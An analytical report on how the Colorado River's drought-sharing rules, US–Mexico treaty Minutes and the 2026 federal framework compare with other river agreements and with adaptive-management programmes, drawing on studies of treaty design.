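Below 1,025 feet, the Guidelines required the secretary to consult the states about further measures. For the conditions that mattered most, then, the states had agreed only to negotiate again. A schedule of AI limits would have the same weakness if it stopped at the highest capability its negotiators thought likely.

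### The 2019 plan and the emergency cuts

In May 2019 the states signed the Drought Contingency Plan, which covered part of the missing range. It started the cuts at a higher lake level, 1,090 feet, and more than doubled the largest cut. California agreed to contribute for the first time, but only if the lake fell to 1,045 feet. The table shows the combined cuts in thousand acre-feet a year, together with Mexico's matching reductions.

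| Forecast level of Lake Mead (feet) | US cut, 2007 Guidelines alone | US cut with the 2019 plan | Mexico's cut after 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,075 to 1,090 | 0 | 200 | 41 |
| 1,050 to 1,075 | 333 | 533 | 80 |
| 1,045 to 1,050 | 417 | 617 | 104 |
| 1,025 to 1,045 | 417 | 867 to 1,017 | 146 to 171 |
| Below 1,025 | 500 | 1,100 | 275 |

At the lowest level the total came to 1.375 maf, just enough to cover the yearly loss of about 1.3 maf. But that loss assumes an ordinary release from Lake Powell, and those were becoming rare. This year's planned release was 7.48 maf, according to minutes of the Colorado River Board of California (2026), and it was the fourth in five years at or below that amount. With a release of 7.48 maf, Lake Mead's yearly loss grows to about 2 maf. The 2019 plan had widened the range of the triggers, but within three years the river had moved outside that range again.

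Further measures followed, each negotiated under pressure. In 2022 the Bureau held back 480,000 acre-feet in Lake Powell and planned to release 500,000 from reservoirs further upstream to keep the lake high enough. That June it told the states to find another 2 to 4 million acre-feet of savings for the following year. It wanted a plan by August, but the states had not agreed on one by then. In 2023 the Lower Basin states offered to save 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026, mostly in return for federal money, and a 2024 supplement to the Guidelines put the offer into effect. The supplement also let the Bureau cut Lake Powell's yearly release to 6.0 million acre-feet.

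The Bureau used that power this spring. After the lowest snowpack since records began in the 1930s, it cut the planned release by about 1.5 maf, to 6.0 maf. It also decided to send between 0.66 and 1 maf downstream from Flaming Gorge, a reservoir on the Wyoming–Utah border. In August the two big lakes together held 12.5 maf, less than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963. The Interior Department itself judges that the 2007 Guidelines were "not robust enough".

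These rules also based cuts on a reservoir's level, which is a late signal. The level reflects the accumulated difference between supply and use, so by the time it falls far enough to trigger a cut, users have already taken the water that an earlier cut might have saved. The 2007 rules for balancing the two lakes delayed cuts further by calling for large releases of 9.0 million acre-feet from Lake Powell between 2015 and 2019, which kept Lake Mead above its first trigger.

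### Amending a treaty by Minutes

The United States and Mexico have a simpler way to change terms. Under their 1944 treaty, the International Boundary and Water Commission, which has a section in each country, records its decisions in documents called Minutes. A Minute takes effect once the commissioners sign it and both governments approve it, according to slides by Resendez (2025). The US Senate does not have to ratify it. This is an adjustment procedure, a way to change an agreement's numbers without each party ratifying the change. The Commission has used it more than 300 times.

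Minute 319, signed in November 2012, tied Mexico's share to the same Lake Mead levels that determined the American cuts. Mexico would give up 50,000 acre-feet at 1,075 feet, 70,000 at 1,050 and 125,000 at 1,025, and would receive extra water if the lake was at or above 1,145 feet. The two governments had argued about the undefined phrase "extraordinary drought", and now used measured lake levels instead. Mexico could also leave part of its water in Lake Mead for later, which helped because an earthquake in 2010 had wrecked canals in the Mexicali Valley.

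The Minute lasted only five years. Its successor, the International Boundary and Water Commission's *Minute No. 323* (2017), extended the measures to 2026 and added a "Binational Water Scarcity Contingency Plan". Mexico's additional savings would begin only after the US states had adopted their own plan, so neither country had to act first. The states finished theirs in 2019, and Mexico's part then took effect. In Minute 330, Mexico agreed to save another 400,000 acre-feet between 2023 and 2026, alongside the American 3 million acre-feet (International Boundary and Water Commission, 2024).

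Both Minutes also provided water and money for the river's delta in Mexico, which upstream use had left mostly dry. In 2014 the two countries released a large pulse of water to imitate a spring flood. The release was popular, but the Colorado River Research Group reports that plants and animals gained more from smaller deliveries to restoration sites that people planted and tended. By December 2025 restoration teams had planted a quarter of a million trees and restored 559 hectares. Beavers, bobcats and wetland birds have returned. Because each Minute expired within a decade, the two governments had regular chances to move money toward what was working.

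The United States and Mexico signed Minute 334 on September 2, 2026, twelve days after the Interior Department issued new rules for the American side. *US, Mexico agree to share CO River shortages* (Wallace, 2026) summarizes the terms. The Lower Basin states lose 1.25 million acre-feet a year in 2027 and 2028, and Mexico loses 250,000. Each cut is one-sixth of the normal share, in line with the 1944 treaty's rule that both countries take the same proportional cut in a drought. If conditions worsen, the two countries will discuss further reductions for 2028. If forecasts show Lake Mead reaching 1,125 feet, they will discuss giving Mexico a share of the extra water.

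Minute 334 also starts a two-year trial of closer salinity monitoring, because salt becomes more concentrated as deliveries shrink. The two governments and a group of nonprofits will each pay a third of about $5.6 million to maintain and study the restored habitat.

The Minutes have a better record than anything the US states negotiated among themselves, but they had an easier task because only two parties have to agree. Mexico's reductions follow a formula based on the American ones, so the hardest bargaining has already happened among the US states. The same procedure has done less on the Rio Grande, where the countries signed Minute 331 in 2024 to give Mexico more ways to deliver the water it owed. Mexico had still delivered only about half of it when the five-year cycle ended in October 2025. A quick way to amend a treaty helps parties who already want to share a loss, but it gives little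 leverage over a party that cannot or will not deliver.

### How the renewal failed

The 2007 Guidelines were deliberately temporary so that their drafters could gain experience with the new rules before making anything permanent. The Guidelines required a review of the results before they expired. The Bureau completed that review in 2020 and formally began work on a replacement in June 2023, which left more than three years to reach a deal.

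The states missed federal deadlines in November 2025 and February 2026. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum brought all seven governors together several times, which no secretary had done in modern history, but they still did not agree. The Associated Press' *Arizona, California and Nevada would share cuts under federal proposal* (2026) describes years of deadlocked talks and threats of lawsuits before the federal plan.

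In 2025 the Bureau explored with the states replacing the fixed duty at Lee Ferry with a proportional one. Lake Powell would have released 65% of the average natural flow over the previous three years. That would be 9.8 maf at the twentieth-century average flow of 15.1 maf, but 6.7 maf at the recent flow of 10.3 maf. The smaller release would leave 3.6 maf for the Upper Basin, slightly less than the roughly 4 maf it uses now, so the Upper Basin states would have had to accept cuts of their own, which they have resisted. A percentage adjusts to the river automatically, but the parties still have to choose the percentage, which determines how they share a shortage just as a fixed amount does.

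A default rule determines what applies if the parties miss the deadline for agreeing on new terms. The 2007 Guidelines had a poor default because it was weaker than the expiring rules, at a time when the river needed stronger ones. If the guidelines had expired without a replacement, the interior secretary would have returned to setting operations year by year under the older criteria. The Interior Department modeled that outcome with cuts of at most 600,000 acre-feet, including Mexico's share, and an ordinary Lake Powell release of 8.23 million acre-feet.

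Nobody expected the government to let that happen, so the real default was whatever the secretary would impose, which the states could not know in advance. When the Bureau published its draft analysis in January 2026, it named no preferred option, to leave room for a deal. This may have made a deal less likely, because each side could keep hoping that the federal decision would favor it.

The decision of August 21, 2026 establishes a ten-year framework within which the department will issue operating rules for two years at a time. Under the framework, cuts to the Lower Basin can reach 3.0 million acre-feet a year, 40% of its normal share, and Lake Powell's yearly release can range from 5.0 to 12.0 million acre-feet. The Upper Basin's contributions are voluntary and stop at 200,000 acre-feet a year. *Federal plan makes steep Colorado River water cuts* (Bolster, 2026) also contrasts the required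 cuts downstream with the voluntary ones upstream.

That outcome gave the Upper Basin states little reason to regret the lack of a deal. When a default treats one side much better than the other, the favored side loses its motive to compromise.

### The rules for 2027 and 2028

The first set of two-year rules is the Interior Department's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). It divides the cut of 1.25 million acre-feet among the three Lower Basin states if they sign an agreement to carry it out.

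| State | Normal share (acre-feet) | Cut (acre-feet) | Cut as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2,800,000 | 760,000 | 27% |
| California | 4,400,000 | 440,000 | 10% |
| Nevada | 300,000 | 50,000 | 17% |

This increases Arizona's present cut by 48%, according to ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026). The states promised another 700,000 acre-feet of voluntary savings in total from 2026 to 2028.

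The new rules for Lake Powell are more flexible than the 2007 Guidelines, which set releases from a table of lake levels. The Bureau now sets releases with the aim of keeping the lake above 3,510 feet, which is 20 feet above the lowest level at which water can reach the turbines of Glen Canyon Dam. If the lake fell below 3,490 feet, all the water would have to pass through outlet pipes that engineers hesitate to rely on for long. When the lake is forecast to be below 3,540 feet on October 1, the Bureau starts from a yearly release of 7.0 maf and can reduce it to 6.0. From October to April, it can revise the release every month as new forecasts come in.

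This protects the dam better than it protects Lake Mead. By the same rough arithmetic, if 6.0 maf were released, about 6.8 maf would reach Lake Mead. The Lower Basin and Mexico would take 7.5 maf even after their cuts, and about 1.3 maf more would be lost, so the lake would still lose about 2 maf in a year.

If the forecast puts Lake Mead below 1,010 feet, the secretary must consult the states and tribes, but no further cut takes effect automatically. The designers may have concluded that no table of cuts would suit the river for long. The drawback is that once the lake falls that low, a farmer can no longer use its level to look up next year's cut.

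The framework fixes the problem of expiry by leaving no gap between one set of rules and the next. The secretary must begin work on the next rules by October 2027, and the states can submit a joint recommendation until May 1, 2028. If they don't, the secretary decides within the published limits. The states know this procedure in advance but not the result, and they have to trust the federal government to choose it fairly.

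Three days after the decision, Nevada asked a federal judge to block the framework, arguing that a flawed analysis put the shortage on the three Lower Basin states, according to Law360's *Nevada Challenges Feds' Plan For Colorado River Shortages*. At the framework's upper limit, the state could lose up to 213,556 of its 300,000 acre-feet, according to Heath (2026), in *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation*. That is more than four times its cut in the two-year rules. Arizona has since joined the suit, and the agency that runs its main canal is waiting for the court's permission to join, the Colorado River Research Group reports.

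The Lower Basin states have been trying to finish the agreement that would divide the 1.25 maf. They had sent a draft to the federal government by December 4, but large farm and city water agencies in California still disagreed about the cutbacks (Hager, 2026, *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains*).

This fallback gives the parties unequal reasons to sign. Without an agreement, the secretary divides the same 1.25 maf according to existing law, which would probably spare much of California's water at Arizona's expense. California's holdouts can therefore wait longer. But without an agreement, nobody may store new water in Lake Mead under the surplus program after December 31. California's cities have used that program heavily, so they also have something to lose, which may do more to get a signature than an appeal to fairness would.

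### Did the clauses buy time?

Defenders of the 2007 Guidelines and their successors can argue that the rules were worth having even if they did not solve the river's problem, because they delayed the shortage and made it less severe. The Interior Department makes a version of this argument in its decision, crediting the agreements since 2000 with allowing the states to run the river by negotiation instead of in court.

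The cuts scheduled for the United States and Mexico from 2022 to 2026 add up to about 3.2 million acre-feet (maf). Later savings were meant to add 3 maf from the United States and 0.4 maf from Mexico. The total of 6.6 maf is more than half of the water that Lakes Powell and Mead held in August. It is only a rough guide to what the rules achieved, because some of the water would have evaporated and users can reclaim some of what they stored. Still, if users had taken most of that water, Lake Powell could well have fallen too low to run its turbines by now.

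The time did not lead to a settlement. The lakes hold about half of what they held when the Guidelines took effect, and the states are again arguing about the Compact, with less water to bargain over. The cushion may have made delay more attractive, because each emergency measure removed pressure that might have forced a deal. That is hard to test. Without the cushion, states with empty reservoirs might instead have gone to court ten years earlier and learned nothing about how to share a cut.

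The triggers worked within the range of conditions their designers had planned for, and problems began outside that range. I doubt the record counts against using triggers at all.

### Australia's moving shares

Australia's Murray–Darling Basin supplies farms and towns in four states and the capital territory. Most irrigators there hold an entitlement, which is a share of whatever water is available. State officials announce an allocation, the percentage of each type of entitlement they can supply. They start low and raise it as rain arrives during the season. A farmer with an entitlement to 100 megalitres receives 40 when the allocation is 40%, without anyone having to declare a drought or amend a contract.

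The Millennium Drought, which lasted from the late 1990s to about 2009, severely tested the water-sharing rules on Australia's Murray River. Some farmers with lower-priority entitlements on the New South Wales side were allocated no water. They could buy it from others, because Australian law lets holders trade water separately from land. Rice growers, who can skip a season, sold water to fruit growers, whose trees would have died without it. Irrigators used about two-thirds less water in 2007–08 than in 2000–01, while the value of what they produced fell much less.

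Proportional shares did not protect the river. If governments have issued too many entitlements, holders can each take their fair percentage and together leave too little water to reach the sea. The Basin Plan of 2012 therefore limited total use to an average of 10,873 gigalitres of river water a year (about 8.8 maf), roughly a fifth below earlier use. The federal government committed about A$13 billion to buying entitlements from willing sellers and making irrigation more efficient.

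The planners calculated that limit from the climate of 1895 to 2009. In 2019, a South Australian royal commission sharply criticized them for leaving out projections of a drier future. The Basin's shares change with the water available each season, but the planners set the limit assuming that the long-term average would hold. The limit is the part of the Basin's system that most resembles the Colorado Compact.

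Australian law requires a review of the Murray–Darling Basin Plan every ten years, and the Murray–Darling Basin Authority scheduled the first for 2026. Unlike the Colorado River's 2007 Guidelines, the Plan does not expire. If the governments cannot agree on changes after a review, the existing limit on water use stays in force. This removes the risk of a period without rules, but it lets anyone who prefers the current terms benefit from delay.

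Changes between reviews have also been contentious. In February 2018 the Australian Senate blocked an amendment that would have returned less water to the northern rivers. New South Wales and Victoria threatened to leave the Plan, but a compromise kept them in. In 2023 Parliament extended several deadlines that the governments were about to miss, although Victoria refused to support the new terms.

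In a chapter of its December report, the Colorado River Research Group presents Australia as proof that bold reform is possible. The comparison is limited because Australia had a national government willing to spend billions on buying back water, and its states had already turned most water rights into shares that an official could scale up or down each month. Western US water law instead ranks users by seniority, so the most senior can receive everything while the most junior receive nothing. Switching to shares after people have built cities that rely on ranked rights would be much harder than starting with shares.

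### A change scheduled sixty years ahead

The Columbia River Treaty between the United States and Canada has been in force since September 1964. Canada built three large dams in British Columbia and operates them to reduce floods and increase power production downstream. In return it receives half of the estimated extra power, an amount the two countries recalculate each year. The United States also paid US$64.4 million in advance for sixty years of guaranteed flood protection.

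The Columbia River Treaty has no expiry date, though either country can end it with ten years' notice. It also specified how flood control would change after sixty years. From September 16, 2024, Canada would no longer have to reserve space in its reservoirs every year. Instead, the United States would have to ask for help when it expected a flood, after making effective use of its own reservoirs, and pay Canada's operating costs and losses.

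That default took effect on schedule even though the countries had not finished modernising the treaty. They had begun talks in 2018 and announced an agreement in principle in July 2024, two months before the change. The agreement would have given the United States planned flood storage for a yearly payment and reduced Canada's share of the power. The United States paused the talks in March 2025, after a change of administration.

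The power clause shows how a formula can become outdated. Negotiators in the 1960s expected the extra power, and so Canada's half of it, to shrink over the decades as American utilities built other kinds of power plants. Canada's half remained valuable for far longer than they expected, and American utilities complain that they now send Canada more than cooperation on the dams is worth. The countries recalculated the amount every year, but always with the method fixed in the treaty.

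On flood control, the scheduled change was more useful than an ordinary expiry date because each country knew decades ahead what would happen if they failed to agree on new terms. Canada would regain control of its reservoirs, and the United States would face more uncertainty and have to pay for any help. This gave both countries a starting point for bargaining. They could still dispute the wording, because the treaty does not specify how many of its own reservoirs the United States must draw down, or how far, before it can ask Canada for help. Emptying them as a precaution would harm farms, fish and power generation downstream.

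Neither government wanted to find out during a flood, so in 2024 they adopted a three-year stopgap under which Canada is paid to provide a smaller amount of planned storage. It expires in 2027, and unless they replace it, the rule written in the 1960s will apply in full.

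## What do studies of many treaties and adaptive programmes show?

Case histories such as the Colorado's can show how a clause worked on one river. Researchers have also compared large numbers of treaties to learn which designs generally go with better relations between neighbours. Ecologists and lawyers have made similar comparisons of adaptive management programmes, which state predictions, monitor results and change the rules when the results differ from the predictions.

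### Which clauses go with cooperation?

Dinar, Katz and colleagues (2014), in *Climate Change, Conflict, and Cooperation*, examined 221 pairs of countries with river treaties ratified between 1948 and 2001. They used the catalogue that grades events from −7 to +7 to score each pair's dealings over water after signing. They gave extreme events more weight by stretching the scale, then averaged the scores. The analysis covers only the 141 pairs with at least one recorded event. The mean score was 54, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the pairs varied) of 57. These figures come from the working paper, and the version published in 2015 reports the same main findings.

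The researchers sorted the treaties by how they divide water. They called a rule specific if it sets out who gets how much, and flexible if the amounts can change. A percentage of the flow is both, while a fixed volume is only specific and a duty to consult is only flexible. They used regression, which estimates how strongly each feature is associated with the score while holding other features constant. The table shows sums of their coefficients, which compare each kind of rule with having no rule for dividing water.

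| Rule for dividing water | Treaty features only | Adding climate and geography | Adding politics and trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific only | −72 | −59 | −62 |
| Flexible only | −60 | −37 | −27 |
| Specific and flexible | −39 | −26 | −20 |

With all the controls included, pairs whose rule was both specific and flexible scored 42 points higher than pairs with a rigid one, a large difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. But they scored only 7 points higher than pairs with a vague, flexible rule, which is probably too small a difference to distinguish from chance in a sample this small. Dinar and colleagues stress the combination of the two features, but their results are strong evidence against fixed amounts and much weaker evidence for preferring a percentage to a promise to talk.

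All the figures in the table are negative, so pairs with no rule had the best relations. This is likely because countries write rules for dividing water when they expect to quarrel about it.

Treaties that allowed the parties to punish violations were associated with scores about 30 points higher. So were treaties with self-enforcement, meaning side payments, shared benefits or links to another issue that make cheating costly. A clause on adapting to droughts, floods or other variation was associated with scores 19 points higher, though the evidence was weaker. Monitoring made no detectable difference. The estimated effect of a joint commission was large but uncertain, because 96% of the pairs had one, which left very few without one for comparison. Overall, each additional mechanism was associated with about 11 more points.

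Procedures for resolving conflict were associated with scores 19 points lower. This is probably because countries that expect trouble insist on having them, as Dinar and colleagues suggest, and not because the procedures cause quarrels. The same kind of selection could also make the other clauses look more effective than they are, since countries that already get on well may find it easier to accept penalties or agree on compensation. The researchers controlled for past military disputes and for trade, which reduces the problem but can't remove it. A stronger test would follow the same pair of countries before and after they added a clause, but this study has only one average per pair.

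Cooperation increased as rainfall became more variable, up to a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 1.03, and then declined. The sample average was 0.87. Erratic rain seems to give neighbours a reason to coordinate until it becomes so erratic that their agreements are hard to keep.

### Other outcomes, and what the events leave out

Tir and Stinnett (2012), in *Weathering climate change*, looked at military conflict rather than diplomatic events. They studied treaty partners from 1950 to 2000 and counted how many of four features each treaty had: joint monitoring, conflict resolution, enforcement, and an intergovernmental body with delegated authority. Water scarcity raised the risk of military conflict, but treaties with more of these features offset the increase.

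The proposed explanation is that scarcity makes cheating more tempting, exposes vague wording, and can leave a willing party unable to deliver. The 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan illustrates the last two problems. Its negotiators kept the water provisions vague so that both publics would accept them, and a drought in 1999 reduced Israel's ability to supply the water it had promised.

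The result is in the same direction as that of Dinar and colleagues, which is somewhat reassuring, but the two studies cover many of the same treaties and years, so they are not independent. The conflict data also include military disputes on any subject, even those unrelated to water.

Mitchell and Zawahri (2015) studied diplomatic claims over particular rivers in *The effectiveness of treaty design in addressing water disputes*. Countries that belonged to the same river basin organisation were more likely to have militarised disputes and less open to third-party settlement, but they were more likely to reach agreement when they negotiated peacefully. Treaties that combined information exchange with enforcement did best at keeping claims from becoming militarised, according to a summary by Dinar and colleagues (2016). The claims data did not yet cover parts of Asia, Africa and Europe, so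 these findings may not hold for some of the world's most contested rivers.

The 2016 study also extended the event data to 2008 and compared pairs with and without treaties. Their average scores on the original scale were almost the same, 1.64 with a treaty and 1.69 without. With all controls included, having a treaty had no statistically significant effect. However, each additional treaty was associated with about 2.2 more points on the stretched scale in every version of the analysis. The researchers suggest that a first treaty is often general and that later ones update it or deal with a specific problem. If so, revising agreements often may help, though friendly countries may simply sign more treaties.

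All the studies based on recorded events measure diplomacy rather than water deliveries. They would count Mexico's signing of Minute 331 in 2024 as cooperation, even though Mexico still delivered only about half of the water it owed. Uneventful deliveries also rarely make the news. The 2016 study had to leave out nearly 80% of its observations because they had no recorded event, and some of those rivers may have been quiet because their agreements worked.

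Bennett and Howe's study of compacts between US states looked at compliance, which is closer to what the agreements are for. Ansink and Ruijs report that the study found higher compliance where compacts divided water proportionally than where they set fixed flows. Unlike countries, however, US states are subject to a federal court.

Another weakness is the age of the data. The main study of treaty design stops in 2001, so its evidence comes from a calmer period. *Reflections on transboundary water conflict and cooperation trends* (Turgul, McCracken and colleagues, 2024) finds that countries have mostly cooperated over shared water since the 1940s, but that conflicts have increased slightly since 2000. Most conflicts concern the quantity of water or projects that one country builds without the others' consent. *What Causes Water Conflict?*, from the Washington research group CSIS, is more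 pessimistic. It reports that cooperative events outnumbered conflicts two to one between 1948 and 2008, but that newer data up to 2019 show the balance shifting towards conflict.

### The arithmetic of breaking an agreement

Ansink and Ruijs use a formal model, which does not rely on event data. In it, a downstream country pays its upstream neighbour to let water through, and the neighbour may cheat when the flow falls too low. The temptation grows as the flow falls because each unit of water is worth more when water is scarce. Using q units is worth 80q − 1.5q² to either country, so each additional unit is worth less than the one before, and additional water beyond about 27 units is worth nothing.

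If the upstream country cheats and cooperation then stops for five years, it would lose about 287 units of benefit in present value, using the paper's numbers. Its immediate gain from cheating depends on the flow and on how the treaty divides the water. In an average year, with a flow of 40, each country receives 20 under all three sharing rules.

| River flow | Gain from cheating: downstream share fixed | Proportional shares | Upstream share fixed |
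|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| 35 | 204 | 126 | 67 |
| 30 | 417 | 204 | 67 |
| 25 | 700 | 297 | 63 |

Cheating is worthwhile wherever the gain from it exceeds 287. As the flow falls from 40 to 30, this gain grows about sixfold if the downstream share is fixed, but only threefold if shares are proportional.

Proportional shares offer less protection against a change in what water is worth. If the upstream country's benefit from water doubled after it signed, the old payment would only just cover its loss in an average year. The country would then lose nothing by ending cooperation, whichever rule the treaty used.

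The threat to stop cooperating is also less credible than the model assumes, because the downstream country would hurt itself by carrying it out. Ansink and Ruijs suggest linking the treaty to something the upstream country wants, such as access to river transport. This fits the statistical finding that treaties with side payments and linked issues are associated with better relations.

They apply the model to three rivers, including the Nile. Egypt expects 55.5 billion cubic metres of water a year under its 1959 agreement with Sudan. Of this, 48 billion is a fixed amount, for which Egypt makes no regular payment. Under the model, this agreement would be fragile. It has lasted partly because Egypt is much more powerful than Sudan and partly because Sudan long used less than its share, and the model leaves out both factors.

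In Canada, Alberta must pass on half of the South Saskatchewan River's flow to its downstream neighbour. When Ansink and Ruijs wrote in 2007, it had always done so, but it had never needed more than the half it could keep. They expected Alberta to be tempted to break the agreement once its growing economy needed more. Compliance with a limit that has never restricted anyone is weak evidence that the limit will hold.

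A proportional rule can also work badly if negotiators choose the wrong percentages, because the rule preserves their mistake. Mendelsohn and Bennett found that a change in the Colorado's average flow wasted more of the water's value under proportional shares than under fixed ones, mainly because the initial proportions were inefficient.

### Which treaties change?

Most water treaties are never amended or replaced. De Bruyne, Fischhendler and Haftel (2020), in *Design and change in transboundary freshwater agreements*, studied what distinguishes those that are. The main predictor of gradual amendment was the lack of a procedure for resolving conflicts. Treaties were more likely to be replaced outright if they had a fixed duration or the countries had a history of military disputes. Countries that had renegotiated a treaty once were more likely to do it again.

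This is compatible with the finding that conflict-resolution clauses go with worse relations, because the two studies measure different things. A pair of countries can argue constantly, settle each argument through the treaty's own procedure, and never amend the text. De Bruyne and colleagues consider that the better route because dialogue can modify the rules without formal renegotiation.

An unchanged text doesn't prove that a treaty works, though. Countries may also leave a treaty alone because they ignore it or because the side that benefits refuses to reopen it. The Colorado River Compact would count as stable if stability meant only that the text hadn't changed.

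Fixed durations are linked to replacement partly because parties that still want a treaty must replace one that expires. Advocates of short treaties see this as an advantage because it gives negotiators a regular occasion to update the terms. Jafroudi (2018), in *Enhancing climate resilience of transboundary water allocation agreements*, used a formal model to examine a drawback. A state considering cheating weighs the immediate benefit against the likely consequences, which depend on whether its neighbour will notice and respond, and how severely. If both know when the treaty ends, a violator near that date has little future cooperation left to lose. Jafroudi finds that a known end date therefore makes free-riding more likely, although it can strengthen compliance in some cases. A state that badly wants a renewal would presumably comply in the final years.

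### Flexible rules are scarce where water is

De Stefano, Duncan and colleagues (2012), in *Climate change and the institutional resilience of international river basins*, mapped where treaties might come under strain. They checked each basin for a treaty and for four mechanisms: a rule for dividing water, a way to manage variability, a procedure for conflicts, and a joint commission. They compared these protections with past and projected swings in the water supply. Many of the basins with large swings and few mechanisms were in Africa. The map shows which basins are exposed, but it can't show whether the mechanisms work because the study includes no record of what happened in basins that had them.

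A newer, larger count suggests the gap remains. In *Transboundary water allocation in practice* (2026), McCracken, Turgul and colleagues coded 768 agreements signed between 1820 and 2025. Only 299 (39%) contain any rule for dividing water. The most common kind of rule for surface water is one the agreement's text never clearly defines, followed closely by fixed quantities. Just under half of the 299 have at least one flexible rule for surface water.

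Flexible rules cover 34% of basins with low water stress and 50% of those with medium stress, but only 20% of those with high stress, or about seven of the 35 basins in that group. They cover 71% of basins with large seasonal swings. McCracken and colleagues think this reflects an assumption of stationarity, which is that a river's flow will keep varying within its past range. Governments write rules for a river that is high in spring and low in autumn, but they are less willing to write them for a long-term change because they want to plan around a dependable supply.

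The two studies define "flexible" differently. McCracken and colleagues include consultations, commissions and general principles such as "equitable use", but not percentages of the flow, which Dinar and colleagues treated as the best example of a rule that is both flexible and specific. A count using Dinar and colleagues' older definition would give different totals. McCracken and colleagues do find a shift over the decades from stated amounts and shares toward general principles. Such principles can still apply after almost any change in the river, but they leave the parties to work out what each owes.

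### What happens when agencies promise to adapt

Treaties seldom require the parties to learn systematically from experience. Public agencies that manage fisheries, forests and dams have been promising to do so since the 1970s, when the ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters and their colleagues developed adaptive management, which treats a policy as an experiment. An agency would predict the effects of each option, try one or more, measure the outcome, and change the policy if the prediction was wrong.

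Walters later reviewed more than 100 attempts at adaptive management, from desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef, in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007). Most had failed because nobody carried out the experiment. In the few cases where somebody did, the monitoring had serious problems. He attributed these failures to a lack of monitoring funds, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of running such a programme. In an earlier review of 25 planning exercises, he had counted seven large experiments, only two of them well designed.

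Walters judged programmes against a demanding standard that he had helped to invent, and an agency that never ran an experiment might still have learned something. But other researchers reached a similar conclusion from a systematic literature search. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, found 1,336 articles on the subject, of which only 61 claimed to describe adaptive management in practice. Those 61 covered 54 projects. Only 13 of the projects had published monitoring data, and even these varied greatly in whether they were based on a model or compared alternative actions.

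Such a search probably misses some real projects, since agency staff have little reason to publish in journals. It also covers ecology rather than law or diplomacy. Still, missing predictions or data would be just as damaging in a treaty. If the parties never write down what they expect a limit to achieve, they can't later agree that it has failed.

### Three decades of experiments at Glen Canyon

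The adaptive management programme at Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River is among the longest-running and best-funded. The dam traps nearly all the sand that once built beaches downstream in the Grand Canyon, and the cold water it releases changed the habitat of native fish. Congress passed a law to protect the canyon in 1992, and the Interior Department set up the programme in 1997. A group of about 25 members, including states, tribes, power customers and environmental groups, advises the interior secretary. A federal research centre does the monitoring, and sales of the dam's electricity pay for most of it.

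In spring 1996, just before the formal programme began, the Bureau of Reclamation ran the first big experiment, releasing 45,000 cubic feet per second for a week to imitate a natural flood. Scientists had predicted that sand would build up on the riverbed over the years, where a flood could lift it onto the banks. Beaches did grow, but much of the sand came from existing sandbars upstream. Ordinary dam releases had been washing new sand away within months.

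That failure was useful because it showed that a flood had to come soon after tributaries delivered fresh sand. The Bureau tested this in 2004 and 2008, and in 2012 the Interior Department adopted a protocol for holding floods whenever enough new sand had arrived. Five floods had followed by 2018. The programme took sixteen years to make a prediction, find it wrong and change the rule.

The protocol still left the decision to officials. In autumn 2021 the tributaries delivered ample sand, but the Interior Department did not release a flood because Lake Powell was so low. Although that may have been sensible, it showed that meeting the measured condition did not oblige anyone to act, and that officials set the programme's purpose aside as soon as it competed with water supply and power.

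Another experiment produced a result that was hard to interpret. Between 2003 and 2006, crews removed about 19,000 rainbow trout from a stretch of river where the trout competed with and ate the humpback chub, an endangered native fish. The chub recovered over the following years. But drought had lowered Lake Powell, so the dam was releasing warmer water, which also suits the chub, and trout had been declining elsewhere in the river. Scientists could not cleanly separate these causes. Members of the Zuni tribe, for whom the area is sacred, also objected to the killing of so many fish there, which was not an objection that more data could have resolved.

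Susskind, Camacho and Schenk, who reviewed the programme in 2010, called it a cautionary tale. They thought it had produced good science but no process for settling what the dam should be run for. This seems a little harsh given the flood protocol that came two years later, but the basic criticism holds. The parties can learn from monitoring what a flood does to a beach, but they still have to decide how much electricity the beach is worth.

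### Plans that oblige nobody to act

Agencies have a reason to favour adaptive management even when they do not intend to practise it, because a promise to adjust later can help win approval for a project now. In the United States, opponents can challenge such a promise in court, and the judgments record where plans fall short.

Fischman and Ruhl (2016), in *Judging adaptive management practices of U.S. agencies*, read all the published federal court opinions on adaptive management up to January 2015. The defects judges criticised most were unclear objectives, a lack of monitoring thresholds, and a failure to say what the agency would do when a threshold was crossed. They call a plan with these gaps "AM-lite". Such a plan lets the agency change its decisions but omits the steps that would let it learn.

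In a 2007 case about the delta smelt, a small endangered fish in California, a judge found the government's plan unlawful because it contained no definite or enforceable standard. Federal and state pumps that supply farms and cities can kill the fish. The plan listed warning signs, but if one appeared, it required only that a group of experts meet. The experts could recommend changes to the pumping, and managers could decline to make them.

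Judges do not object to flexibility itself. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld a plan for a large gas field in Wyoming that specified how far wildlife numbers could fall before the agency had to respond. Court cases are not a representative sample, because opponents challenge the plans they think they can beat. American judges also give agencies wide discretion, so a poor plan can survive a lawsuit. Treaties are in a worse position, because there may be no court with jurisdiction to decide whether a promise to adapt requires anything of the parties.

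### Counting ducks

Adaptive management can work as its inventors intended. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has used it to regulate mallard hunting since 1995. Biologists disagreed about whether hunting reduces the population or mostly kills ducks that would have died anyway, and about how strongly crowding limits breeding. Without waiting for them to agree, the Service built four models to represent the competing views, each of which predicts the next spring's population.

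Every year the Service compares the models' predictions with a count of breeding ducks and updates each model's weight using Bayes' rule. The new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability of the observed count under that model. If two models start at 50% each and the count was three times as probable under one of them, that model's weight rises to 75%. The weights and the latest count determine which of a few preset hunting seasons the Service should choose.

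Several conditions make duck hunting easier to manage this way than a river. The survey began in 1955, long before the programme, so it needed no new funding. Every spring it shows how well the models predicted duck numbers. Hunters and conservationists both want plenty of ducks. When the pandemic stopped the survey in 2020 and 2021, the Service could rely on the models' predictions for a while because it had written them down.

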